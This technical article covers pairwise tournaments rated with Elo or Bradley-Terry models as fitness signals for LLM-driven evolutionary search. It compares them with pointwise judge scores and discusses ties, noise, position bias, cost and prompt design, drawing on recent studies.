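# Pairwise tournaments and Elo or Bradley-Terry ratings as fitness signals in open-ended search

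## What it means to rank search candidates by matches

Evolutionary search keeps a set of solutions to a problem, alters some, discards the weaker ones and repeats the process to improve them. Language models can rewrite a prompt, merge two scientific hypotheses or propose a different version of a program, so researchers now run evolutionary searches over all of these. Each search needs a way to tell which solutions are better, and sometimes a computer program can measure this. Where there is no trusted measure, several recent systems have a language model compare solutions two at a time and convert the wins and losses into ratings, much as chess federations rate players.

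A *candidate* is one hypothesis, text, prompt or program in the search. *Fitness* is the number or ranking the search uses to decide which candidates to keep and develop. The *judge* is the language model that assesses candidates. In *pointwise scoring*, it scores each candidate without seeing the others. In a *match*, it sees two candidates and names the better one or declares a tie. A *rating* is a number that summarizes a candidate's match results, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

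### One hypothesis in one round

The search generates candidates, assesses them, selects some, varies those to make new ones, and repeats. *HypoEvolve* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop for drug repurposing, which looks for new uses of existing drugs. A language model first reads retrieved papers and writes six hypotheses. Each one proposes a drug for a given cancer and explains how the drug's targets could matter in that cancer.

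In a run on endometrial cancer, one hypothesis concerned lapatinib, a breast cancer drug. The model generated it through an operation the researchers call inspiration, which uses two existing hypotheses as starting points for a different explanation. New hypotheses like this one enter a pool of six current candidates and six offspring. The judge compares every pair in the pool, so each hypothesis is in eleven of the 66 matches. The judge is instructed to assess how specific each hypothesis is to the named cancer, what evidence implicates the proposed target, and whether the hypothesis makes a concrete prediction that an experiment could refute. A statistical model converts the results into a fitness value for each hypothesis, and the six with the highest values stay. The lapatinib hypothesis ranked first in the second and third generations. In the standard configuration, the search stops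 after the third generation and returns the top-ranked hypothesis.

No laboratory result entered at any point in this round. The hypothesis rose because a language model, reading it beside its rivals, preferred it.

Other systems use the rating at different points in the loop. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) uses it to select parents, with higher-rated candidates more likely to be chosen. The method in *AutoSG* (2026), which generates programs for solving optimisation problems, uses it to pick the final answer. *Tournament of Prompts* (2025) uses it as the fitness function for evolving prompts, replacing a hand-written or learned one. In *OpenDeepThink* (2026), the judge also gives a short reason for each verdict, which the model that revises the candidates receives as feedback.

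### When a program can keep the score

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, evolve computer programs, which other code can run and score. Suppose the task is to pack items into as few containers as possible. A short evaluator runs each candidate on a set of test loads, checks that everything fits, and counts the containers. There is little need for a judge here, because the count takes little compute, is the same every time, and is what the researcher wants to reduce.

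A hypothesis about a cancer drug offers nothing comparable. The real test is an experiment, and Liu and colleagues cite the cost of experiments as the reason for looking for another signal. Essays are even harder to evaluate, since no experiment could determine how good one is.

One could write a formula anyway, but it can go wrong, as an example from the same researchers shows. To check their finished hypotheses against outside data, they used DepMap, a collection of laboratory screens that record how strongly cancer cells depend on individual genes for survival. An obvious score for a drug is how strongly the cells depend on the genes it targets. Under that score, answering "thalidomide" every time ranks first, counting ties, in 30 of the 31 cancer types with matching cell lines, because the score rewards genes that many cancers need. A search that used this score as its fitness would presumably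 have filled up with thalidomide. To correct for the bias toward widely needed genes, the researchers subtracted each gene's typical importance across all cancers, and they kept even the corrected score out of the search.

The choice of fitness signal depends on whether there is a test that needs few resources and that the researcher trusts and is willing to use. Writing candidates as code does not guarantee such a test. *AutoSG* deals with optimisation problems in which each evaluation takes substantial resources, so its judge ranks the solver programs without running them on test problems. In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) evolve small programs that reward a learning agent for its behaviour. They run the programs but deliberately withhold any measure of the agent's success, and a judge compares image sequences of the agents instead.

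### Where the method comes from

The psychologist Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to use comparisons to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. A person who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always give the same answer, and Thurstone used this inconsistency as his data. Two specimens are far apart in quality if an observer prefers one of them 99 times in 100, and close together if the figure is 55 in 100. Enough of these proportions place all the specimens on one scale.

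Thurstone also thought that an unusually fine specimen probably makes the one beside it look worse, though only slightly for something as complex as handwriting. In a later essay in *The Measurement of Value*, he called the unit of his scale "frankly subjective" and added that the method still provides formal checks of internal consistency. Both remarks about the scale apply when a language model judges hypotheses. The match results can show that the model's judgments are inconsistent, but not that consistent judgments are wrong.

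Liu and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model to turn match results into fitness, as does *OpenDeepThink*. According to Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have been the first to propose the model, in 1929, for chess competitions. Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952, and others rediscovered it later. Bradley came to the subject from taste tests, in which people judge more easily when they have only a few samples at a time.

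The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a strength, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make all the results together most likely, so it can compare items that were never paired. Bradley works through a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The third and fourth versions were never compared with each other, but both were compared with the other two, and the fitted strengths imply that tasters would choose the third over the fourth about 62 times in 100.

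Another of his examples shows that a rating reflects the preferences of a particular judge or mixture of judges. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first taster preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second preferred it in seven of ten. The tasters had clear preferences and disagreed, but pooling their results gave the three diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, which looks like near indifference.

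The other rating these systems borrow, Elo, comes from chess. The physicist Arpad Elo revised the rating system of the United States Chess Federation, which has used his version since 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. Elo (1978) explains in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that a difference between two ratings converts into a probability of winning. After a game, the players' ratings change according to the gap between the actual and expected results, so an outsider gains more from a win than a favourite does. The Elo method therefore updates ratings one result at a time, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once. Elo warned that a ranking from a single event is not always reliable, because performances vary. He also considered his system suitable for any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs.

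### Fitness from contests

Angeline and Pollack (1993), in *Competitive Environments Evolve Better Solutions for Complex Tasks*, observed that researchers in evolutionary computing usually build a fitness function that takes no account of the rest of the population. Writing one requires a good deal of knowledge about the problem, and they argued that a problem understood that well may already have been solved, or may be handled more efficiently by another method. For many complex tasks, such a function is impractical or impossible to write. They proposed making fitness depend on the other members of the population, so that the search only needs to establish that one individual is better than another.

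*Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* applied the idea to programs that play tag. The paper explains that contests avoid a paradox in which a researcher needs an expert player to test against before evolving one. It also lists ways to arrange the contests, including matching a new player against everyone, matching it against the previous best, and running a knockout tree. Later work added ratings. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), learning agents played one another, and their Elo ratings determined which were eligible for evolution.

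Matches between hypotheses measure what the researcher wants less directly than the matches in this work do. When two programs play tag, the rules of the game determine the result, and the researcher wants programs that win. The 2019 paper likewise treats its agents' win rate against other agents as the objective. With hypotheses, a judge reads two of them and gives an opinion, but the researcher wants a hypothesis that is true or useful, which the judge may not recognise. The older results show that a search can run on relative fitness alone, but they provide much weaker support for the claim that a language model's verdicts will lead the search to true or useful hypotheses.

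### Two meanings of "tournament"

In the systems described so far, a tournament is a set of matches that produces a rating. Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating research hypotheses, uses the word this way. The word has an older meaning in genetic algorithms, where *tournament selection* draws a few candidates at random and lets the fittest breed. This method uses fitness values that have already been assigned and doesn't produce new ones. *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) compares it with other rules for choosing parents, such as selection in proportion to fitness. *Tournament Selection*, in the Watchmaker software manual, describes a version that it says "isn't much of a tournament at all", in which a random number decides whether the fitter of two candidates is selected.

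The search by Liu and colleagues contains both. The judge decides the 66 matches, which yield the fitness values. To choose a parent, the program draws two of the six surviving hypotheses at random and takes the one with the higher fitness. This step needs no judge and almost no computation. Under this rule the strongest of the six wins a third of the draws, the fifth wins one in fifteen, and the weakest never wins. If the program drew three at a time, the strongest would win half the draws and the two weakest would never win. Miller and Goldberg (1995) describe this effect in general terms in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*. The more competitors there are in each draw, the more strongly selection favours the fittest.

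Confusing tournament selection with ranking by matches can make a method seem better supported than it is. Triantafyllidis and colleagues rank their candidates with a tournament of judged matches and cite Goldberg and Deb for the remark that tournament-style ranking is a standard selection mechanism in evolutionary computing. Goldberg and Deb analysed how to choose parents once fitness is known, so their analysis is not evidence about whether a judge's matches measure fitness well.

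### Noise, consistency and cost

How well matches rank candidates depends partly on how noisy they are. A judge may reverse its verdict when it sees the same pair again, or when the two candidates swap places in the prompt. To counter the second tendency, called position bias, *OpenDeepThink* randomises the order in every comparison. *AutoSG* combines many results, on the grounds that this reduces both randomness and position bias. That is reasonable for errors that fall in either direction, but it doesn't correct a preference that the judge brings to every match, such as a liking for longer texts. Pointwise scores, the alternative to matches, have faults too. *AutoSG* uses matches because of what it describes as the inherent score inflation of pointwise methods.

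A judge that always gives the same answer for each pair may still not produce a consistent order. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) describes a popular approach to ranking, which is to rate items along one dimension and sort them by rating. But a judge might prefer A to B for its evidence, B to C for its novelty, and C to A because it is easier to test. No set of ratings along one dimension can match all three preferences, though the fitting procedure will still return numbers. Bradley reports that the Bradley–Terry model usually fitted his data on food and consumer products. When it didn't, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. This is a concern for open-ended search, which is supposed to produce candidates unlike the rest.

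Pairwise ranking can also require many comparisons, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. Doubling a pool from 12 to 24 raises the count from 66 to 276. A standard run of HypoEvolve compares 15 pairs at the start and 66 in each of three generations, for a total of 213 comparisons to assess 24 candidates. Pointwise scoring could assess them in 24 calls. Comparing every pair is barely practical for larger sets. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) used language models to judge which of two examination questions was harder. One set contained 667 questions, which form 222,111 pairs, so the study sampled a small fraction of them and used a Bradley-Terry model to place the questions on a common scale. *OpenDeepThink* compares each candidate with four random opponents, so the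 number of comparisons grows in proportion to the pool. With fewer comparisons, each rating rests on fewer verdicts, and a single bad verdict can distort it more.

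## When to compare candidates in pairs and when to score them singly

Matches are worth the extra judge calls only if they rank the candidates better than pointwise scores do. Studies that test this have conflicting results, partly because judges' scores fail in different ways on different tasks.

### How errors in scores affect a ranking

A simple model splits a pointwise score into three parts:

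score = *q* + *b* + *e*

Here *q* is the candidate's quality on the judge's scale, *b* is a bias that is the same for every candidate, and *e* is noise that changes from one call to the next. If a judge gives every candidate two points too many, *b* is 2, but the ranking doesn't change because the two points cancel when the search compares scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a related case with answers to chatbot prompts. A correction that brought five judges' scores closer to reference scores, without reversing their order, raised the correlation with the reference by about 23 percent on average but made almost no difference to how well the scores picked out the best answer.

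Noise does not cancel, because each call draws a new value of *e*. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and one candidate is better than another by *d* points, the better one gets the higher score with probability Φ(*d* / (σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides realistic numbers for this formula. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of good answers to 29 tasks on a scale from 1 to 10, and each model scored every answer 50 times. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average scores of the two answers in a pair typically differed by only 0.19 points under one model and 0.36 under the other. By the formula, one score per answer would rank a pair the same way as the averages about 59 to 66 percent of the time. Averaging five scores per answer would raise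 this to between 69 and 83 percent but would take ten calls per pair.

Score compression makes the same noise more harmful. Suppose a judge gives nearly every competent candidate between 8 and 9, so that a real difference of one point shows up as 0.2 points. If the noise stays at σ = 0.6, the chance of ordering the two candidates correctly falls from 88 percent to 59 percent.

Rounding can then remove the remaining difference. Candidates that deserve 7.8 and 8.3 both get an 8. Averaging repeated scores helps if noise sometimes pushes one candidate to a 7 or a 9, since the averages will then differ. If the judge gives both candidates an 8 every time, averaging can't separate them.

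If two candidates both score 8 but one is better, the search has used two judge calls and must still choose at random, so it is right half the time. Comparing the two directly takes one call and is more accurate if the judge picks the better one 70 percent of the time.

How much this matters depends on how often scores tie. If a share *t* of pairs tie, and the scores order the other pairs correctly with probability *p*, a search that breaks ties at random orders *t*/2 + (1 − *t*)*p* of all pairs correctly. With *p* at 75 percent and 60 percent of pairs tied, it gets 60 percent right, well below the pairwise judge's 70 percent. If only 10 percent tie, it gets 72.5 percent right, slightly better than the pairwise judge.

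### How often scores tie, and what matches recover

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from different language models. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values, and 67 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Only 16 percent of pairs tied in the reference scores, so most of the pairs that GPT-5 scored equally had different reference scores.

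The study measures the damage by recovery, which is zero when the judge's favourite is no better on average than a random pick and 100 percent when it is as good as the best available answer. Recovery with GPT-5's scores was 21 percent. Across all the answers, the scores had a respectable 0.47 correlation with the reference, but much of it came from differences between prompts, since every model's answers to some prompts were poor by both the judge's scores and the reference. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, which is the relevant figure for a search because a search compares candidates for the same task.

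To see whether matches would help, Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer singly and by comparing the two in a match. Ties fell from 59.8 percent of pairs under scoring to 3.9 percent in matches. The scores had tied in 3,662 pairs where the reference favoured one answer. In matches, the judge named a winner in nearly all of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent. Accuracy was 66 percent when the reference scores were close and rose to 94 percent when they were far apart.

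The study also tested the choice that a search more often faces, which is picking the best of several candidates. Matches did not always help there:

| Test | Judge | Recovery from scores | Recovery from matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, some of the six matches, 3,741 prompts | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of four, all six matches, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
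| Best of four, all six matches, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The 61.2 percent is probably too high for candidates of similar quality, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In the tests with all six matches, pairwise matches did worse than single scores and used more than twice as many tokens, the word fragments providers charge for. Matches may have done worse because each answer plays only three, so one wrong verdict can keep the best answer from coming first.

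These two tests are small, however, and the results for GPT-5 look unstable. Its scores recovered 79.8 percent on these 40 prompts, against 21.0 percent on the 5,000. Using four of the six matches also recovered more than using all six (73.2 percent against 68.6), which looks more like chance than a real effect. The evidence is firm that matches break ties well between two candidates, but their benefit for larger groups is uncertain.

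The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of method. When five models scored the same sample of 500 prompts, recovery from single scores ranged from 18.6 percent for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4 percent for GPT-5.2. The task matters too. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that judge answers, only 19 percent of pairs tied and single scores recovered 87 percent, which leaves little for matches to add. In a pilot that resembles a search more closely, with four answers from one model to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's scores tied in 69 percent of pairs and recovered just 2 percent.

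### A test on programs with known results

Programming contests allow a cleaner comparison, because hidden test cases settle which programs are correct. *OpenDeepThink* drew 500 pairs of programs, each with one that had passed the tests and one that had failed, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge them without seeing the results. Gemini picked the passing program 86.2 percent of the time when comparing the two directly. The paper reports 59.2 percent accuracy for judging programs singly.

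The two figures measure different things. The pointwise judge labelled each program correct or incorrect, and a pair counted as a success only if both labels were right. The judge recognised 96.4 percent of the passing programs but only 62.2 percent of the failing ones, so both programs got the same label in about 40 percent of pairs, nearly always because the judge approved both. A search that broke those ties at random would pick the passing program about 79 percent of the time. This would reduce the advantage of matches to about seven points, from 27 in the published figures.

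The pattern of errors also shows that a constant bias can harm a ranking when the scale has a maximum score. A generous judge pushes both good and mediocre candidates to that maximum, so the ranking no longer separates them. On a scale with no maximum, the same bias raises every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The paper supports the diagnostic with two controls that each use 300 calls per problem, close to the full search's 285. In the first, the judge gave 14 separate verdicts on each of 20 initial programs, and the program with the most approvals was selected. On the 64 hardest problems, the selected program passed 26 percent of the time. The full search reached 50 percent, but it had also improved its programs over three generations. When it ranked the 20 initial programs using 40 matches, its first choice passed 23 percent of the time. Among initial programs, then, 40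 matches selected about as well as 280 single verdicts. Matches saved many calls, but this control does not show that they select better programs.

The second control also let the baseline improve its programs. The model revised each program six times on its own, and the judge then gave eight verdicts on each result. The two pools ended up similar, with pass rates of 33 percent in the baseline and 36 percent in the full search. The program the baseline chose passed on 41 percent of problems, while the top-rated program from the full search passed on 50 percent.

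The paper attributes the nine points entirely to selection, which goes a little too far because the pools still differed and nine points amount to about six problems. This is still the fairest of the three comparisons, and matches did better in it. Ties again caused part of the trouble, because eight verdicts often left several programs with the same top count. All the programs in that top group were correct on only six of the 64 problems.

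Matches did not help on every subject. The researchers also ran the search on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions from many fields. Over two generations, the accuracy of the top-rated answer rose from 56 to 61 percent in mathematics and fell from 75 to 50 percent in the humanities and social sciences. There were only eight humanities and social science questions, so the fall is a difference of two correct answers.

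### Winners without a real difference

A match nearly always produces a winner, even when the candidates are equally good. Yagubyan ran 50 matches for each of the 29 pairs of answers, in addition to the 50 rounds of scoring. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that pair. The judges never changed their verdict for about a third of the pairs, but for 28 percent, more than one verdict in five went against the majority. It took an average of 11 matches per pair to reproduce the 50-match majority 95 percent of the time.

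The study concludes that a forced choice can produce a winner even when the difference between candidates is weak or nonexistent. This is a good reason not to read much into a single win. It does not show that scores would be steadier, because under the noise model above, rescoring each answer once would reverse their order in roughly a third or more of cases. Scores do at least show when two candidates are close, which a win or loss alone does not. The study is also small, and both judges are older, inexpensive models from one company.

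Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that unstable verdicts matter less than they seem to. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge should be inconsistent about candidates of nearly equal strength, and misordering them does little harm to the ranking. The quality of the ranking depends on whether the judge gets the clearly unequal pairs right. A simulation and two collections of texts with human ratings supported this. In a search, random errors between near-equals are therefore mostly harmless, because either candidate would have been a good one to keep.

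The argument is weaker if the errors all fall in the same direction. A judge that cannot find a difference in quality may decide on style, and the search will then select for style every generation. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily this happens. They took pairs of chatbot answers for which they already knew the judge's preference and told a language model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The rewritten answer then won about 35 percent of direct comparisons. When the judge instead scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, its preference changed in about 9 percent of cases.

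In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction in the prompt and differed only in style, so a tie was the correct result. Single scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of these pairs, while matches tied in 2 to 7 percent. Single scores also ranked answers that followed all the instructions above confident-sounding answers that broke some of them, so the ties were not simply due to coarse scoring. This ranking held even when the confident-sounding answer broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of matches dropped sharply.

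These results come from four old open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. The formatting tests also used a criterion that a judge can check item by item, such as whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs. The originality of a hypothesis is harder to check that way, so single scores might work less well for it.

Studies of other material suggest that the weakness is not limited to text. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) examined models that judge recorded speech. One model gave a recording and a louder version of it exactly the same scores, but preferred the louder version in 59 percent of matches. In matches, the judges also consistently preferred speech with richer content, a preference that did not appear in their scores. Matches bring out small preferences like these, and the researcher has to find out which ones reflect quality.

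Landesberg and Tripathi and colleagues both found that matches break nearly all ties, but they studied different kinds of ties, which helps to reconcile their results. In Landesberg's data, the tied answers usually differed in quality according to the reference scores, and the judge mostly chose the better one. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs with no real difference in quality, and the judge chose by style. The value of matches in a search therefore depends on how often candidates with equal scores really differ in quality. If the search makes new candidates by lightly rewriting old ones, many of those ties may be genuine. Landesberg's result also depends on the reference scores. If a confident style raises those scores too, some of the verdicts that counted as correct were based on style.

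### Where single scores did as well

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) compared the two methods on arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The aim was to predict which of two replies had persuaded the poster. A language model first identified 29 features of the replies, such as concrete illustrations or a confrontational tone. A judge then either scored each exchange on all the features in one call or compared it with 16 others on those features. A Bradley-Terry model turned these comparisons into a value for each feature.

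Predictions from single scores were right 62.6 percent of the time, and predictions from matches 61.4 percent. The margin of error was more than three points, so the methods performed about equally well. Rating the 1,600 exchanges in the test set took 1,600 calls with single scores and 25,600 with matches, or 16 per exchange.

The comparison differs from a search because a statistical model learned from known outcomes how much weight to give each feature, and a search without a trusted measure has no such outcomes to learn from. Matches also kept the features somewhat more distinct, although this did not improve the predictions. Relying on a judge's overall impression looks risky too, because when the judge directly predicted which reply had been persuasive, it was right 56.9 percent of the time, and the number of words in the reply predicted the outcome slightly better.

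*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) likewise found no significant overall difference between the methods. Many judges gave every reply the same score, which made their scores useless for ranking. Where the scores did vary, they could be better than matches. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B's scores for coherence agreed with the reference labels more closely than its matches did (0.35 versus 0.25 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement).

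A small test can show which of these situations applies. The researcher scores a few dozen candidates from the actual search to see how many tie, then scores some of them again to see how much the scores vary from noise. The candidates should be hard to tell apart. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main test, the correlation between judge and reference rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the good answers.

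### Choosing a method, or combining them

Pairwise matches work well when most candidates are good and the search has to find the best of them. Individual scores bunch together at that stage, but a direct comparison can still pick up a difference. The pool should be small enough for each candidate to play several matches, and the judge should be able to recognise quality on the task. If the judge tends to reward confident or wordy candidates, matches will probably make that bias worse.

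Pointwise scoring suits cases where a candidate must meet a fixed standard, because a match can show that one hypothesis is better than another even when both are worthless. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric grading and student feedback as uses that need a calibrated absolute judgment. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that checks each step of a process against a criterion as it happens, when there may be no second candidate to compare. A constant bias matters in these cases, because a judge that scores two points too high passes candidates that should fail.

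Scores are also easier to reuse. If the judge and its instructions stay the same, the search can compare a score from the first generation with one from the tenth. A rating from matches depends on the opponents, so a new candidate has to play some of the old ones before their ratings are comparable. In very large pools, the number of matches needed may be reason enough to score candidates singly. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly favors pointwise scoring when each candidate needs an independent, specific score, and pairwise judging for rankings in which relative quality matters more.

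The two methods can be combined. A search with 200 candidates could score each one once, keep the best 20, and run a match between every pair of those. That takes 200 scores and 190 matches, while a round robin among all 200 would take 19,900 matches. Even coarse scores can usually identify the clearly weaker candidates, so the search can remove those first and use its matches on the candidates that scores don't distinguish well.

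If 60 candidates tie at the cut-off score and the filter keeps only 20 of them, the choice among them is random. The search can instead let the whole tied group through, or score the group again and use the averages. The judge may also give a low score to an unusual candidate that would have won its matches, and the filter then removes it permanently. Letting through a few low-scoring candidates, chosen at random, would show how often this happens.

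Neither Landesberg nor *OpenDeepThink* tested a filter followed by matches, but Landesberg's figures for the 7,000 pairs allow a rough estimate for a similar rule, which uses the scores where they differ and holds a match only where they tie. This rule would order about 77 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 60.5 percent for scores alone and 80.6 percent for matches on every pair. It makes no sense with only two candidates, because a match takes one call and scoring both takes two. It is useful in a larger pool, where each candidate's score can be reused in comparisons with all the others.

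The closest design Landesberg tested uses extra scores instead of matches. The judge scored each of four answers once and stopped if the best was clearly ahead. Otherwise it scored the top two again, up to three times in all. In a simulation on 500 prompts, this rule picked the best answer 51.0 percent of the time with an average of 7.7 calls. Scoring every answer five times took 20 calls and reached 51.4 percent, while scoring each once reached 48.4 percent. A single match between the top two might work better than rescoring them, given how well matches did on tied pairs.

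Pairwise comparisons can also supply the criteria for scoring candidates singly. Arnaudo and colleagues tried this on 200 artificial cover letters in which they had planted 16 relevant differences between the applicants. One model compared letters in pairs and described how they differed, and another grouped the descriptions into a list of features. When a judge then scored each letter singly on those features, the scores tracked 15 of the 16 planted differences. When a stronger model instead read all the letters at once and proposed the features, the scores tracked 13. The comparisons raised the cost to $3.67, against $0.26 for the stronger model's approach. A long search could spread that cost by drawing up the list once and using it to score every later candidate.

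## How to run a single match with a model as judge

In a match, the judge receives a prompt containing the task, the criteria and two candidates, and a program reads the verdict from its reply. Small choices in this process can change which candidate wins. When Yagubyan reworded a judging prompt without changing its meaning, the judge's majority preference changed in 5 of 20 cases. The prompt's wording should therefore stay the same throughout a search.

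### What to ask and what to show

The criteria define what "better" means. Without them, the judge may apply different standards to different pairs, which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call situational preference in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. When they had judges write a rubric for a question before comparing the answers, verdicts that depended on answer order fell by 16.1 percent. Deeper reasoning helped only a little. In a search, it makes sense to write one rubric for the whole task, because a new rubric for each pair would let the standard change again.

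The judge should see the same kinds of information about both candidates. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) have a judge compare proposed changes to machine-learning code before anyone runs them. The prompt includes a description of each change, an explanation of why it should help and an outline of how to implement it. Of all the parts they tried removing, the explanation and the outline contributed most to accuracy.

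The judge's prompt should leave out who wrote each candidate. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, regardless of who actually wrote it. A candidate's current rating could sway a judge in a similar way, so the prompt should leave that out too.

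### Position bias

Position bias can favour the first candidate or the second, and its strength varies widely between judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in 21 judges by showing them pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. The favoured position won 69 percent of the time with Qwen 3 8B and 58 percent with GPT-5.4, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfectly balanced. A judge that is balanced on average can still change individual verdicts when the order is swapped, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. In the 16 judges they tested for this, swapping the order changed a median of 9 percent of verdicts on the chatbot answers and 17 percent on a harder set with objectively correct answers.

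Judges are much less consistent on some other material. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which deals with advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges were inconsistent after a swap 31 percent of the time on average, and the best of them 24 percent of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent 78.7 percent of the time on one set of long texts.

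The direction of position bias can also change with the task. Brocai and Becker looked at cases where GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict after the order of the two texts was swapped. It had favoured the first text in 97 percent of these cases when judging how readable school texts were, but in only 3 percent when judging student essays. A correction worked out on one task could therefore make judgments on another worse.

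A high reversal rate also helps identify the cause. Suppose a judge has a stable preference between two candidates but makes random mistakes, picking its preferred one with probability *p* on each call. Its verdicts in the two orders then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first candidate with probability *q*, they disagree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is between one half and one. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied these formulas to four families of open-weight models. Gemma 2 reversed 78.8 percent of its verdicts, too many for random mistakes alone, and solving the second formula gives a *q* of about 0.88. Below one half, the reversal rate can't separate the two causes. Repeating some matches in the same order can separate them, because a judge that follows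 position will repeat its verdict until the order changes.

### Three ways to treat it

A search can show each pair once in random order, show it in both orders and average the results, or show it in both orders and count a vote only when the verdicts agree. Imagine a judge that always picks the first candidate, in a match between A and B:

| Treatment | Calls | What the search records |
|---|---|---|
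| Random order | 1 | A win for A or for B, with equal chance |
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | Half a point each, which is a tie |
| Both orders, vote only if they agree | 2 | No vote for either |

If a judge decides by position alone, randomizing the order makes it fair on average, but each result is still random. In a round robin among eleven candidates, each would play ten matches and win five on average. About two of the eleven would win seven or more by luck, and the search would treat them as strong candidates. Putting every candidate first in exactly half of its matches would give each one exactly five wins without adding any matches, but the individual verdicts still wouldn't show which candidate is better.

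Averaging the verdicts from both orders gives the same expected result as a single call in random order, without the randomness of choosing an order. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common practice in which two conflicting verdicts become a tie. The tie loses information when the judge slightly prefers one candidate but its position bias outweighs that preference. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that a reversal does not mean the swapped order was the worse one to use. If one candidate is better, one of the two conflicting verdicts is right, so a single call in random order would be right half the time on such pairs.

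The third treatment, which Ji and Ding use, discards the conflicting verdicts. It reduced the spread in their results between runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points, but left some pairs without a verdict. Ranking candidates by their number of votes, as Ji and Ding do, can then penalise a candidate for close matches. Suppose X beats one opponent in both orders and gets conflicting verdicts against three others, while Y beats two opponents and loses to two. Y leads by two votes to one, even though X never lost. If each conflicting verdict counted as half a point, X would lead by 2.5 to 2.

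For ratings, averaging the verdicts from both presentation orders is usually best, because a conflict then counts as evidence that the candidates are close, which they often are. In Brocai and Becker's readability test, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66 percent of the closest quarter of pairs and on 96 percent of the most unequal quarter. Even a badly biased judge can be useful when its verdicts are averaged this way. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22 percent of the pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78 percent.

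Judging both orders doubles the number of calls. If the judge has little position bias, it may be better to use those calls to judge each pair once, in random order, against twice as many opponents. Requiring the two orders to agree suits one-off decisions in which a wrong choice is worse than no choice. A fixed order is never a good idea, because position bias then distorts the ratings and can create circular preferences.

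### Reasoning, verdicts and failed replies

A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so an explanation can influence only a verdict that comes after it. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked judges to put the verdict on the first line, which makes it easy to find but prevents any explanation below from affecting it. If the verdict comes last, the judge may reach the length limit before giving it. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in seven of their judges, partly because it could use up the permitted length before a verdict appeared.

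A judge's explanation is also weak evidence of why a candidate won. The judges in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* rarely mentioned the feature of the recording that had changed their verdict. So if a search passes the judge's explanation to the model that revises the candidates, that explanation may not give the real reason for the verdict.

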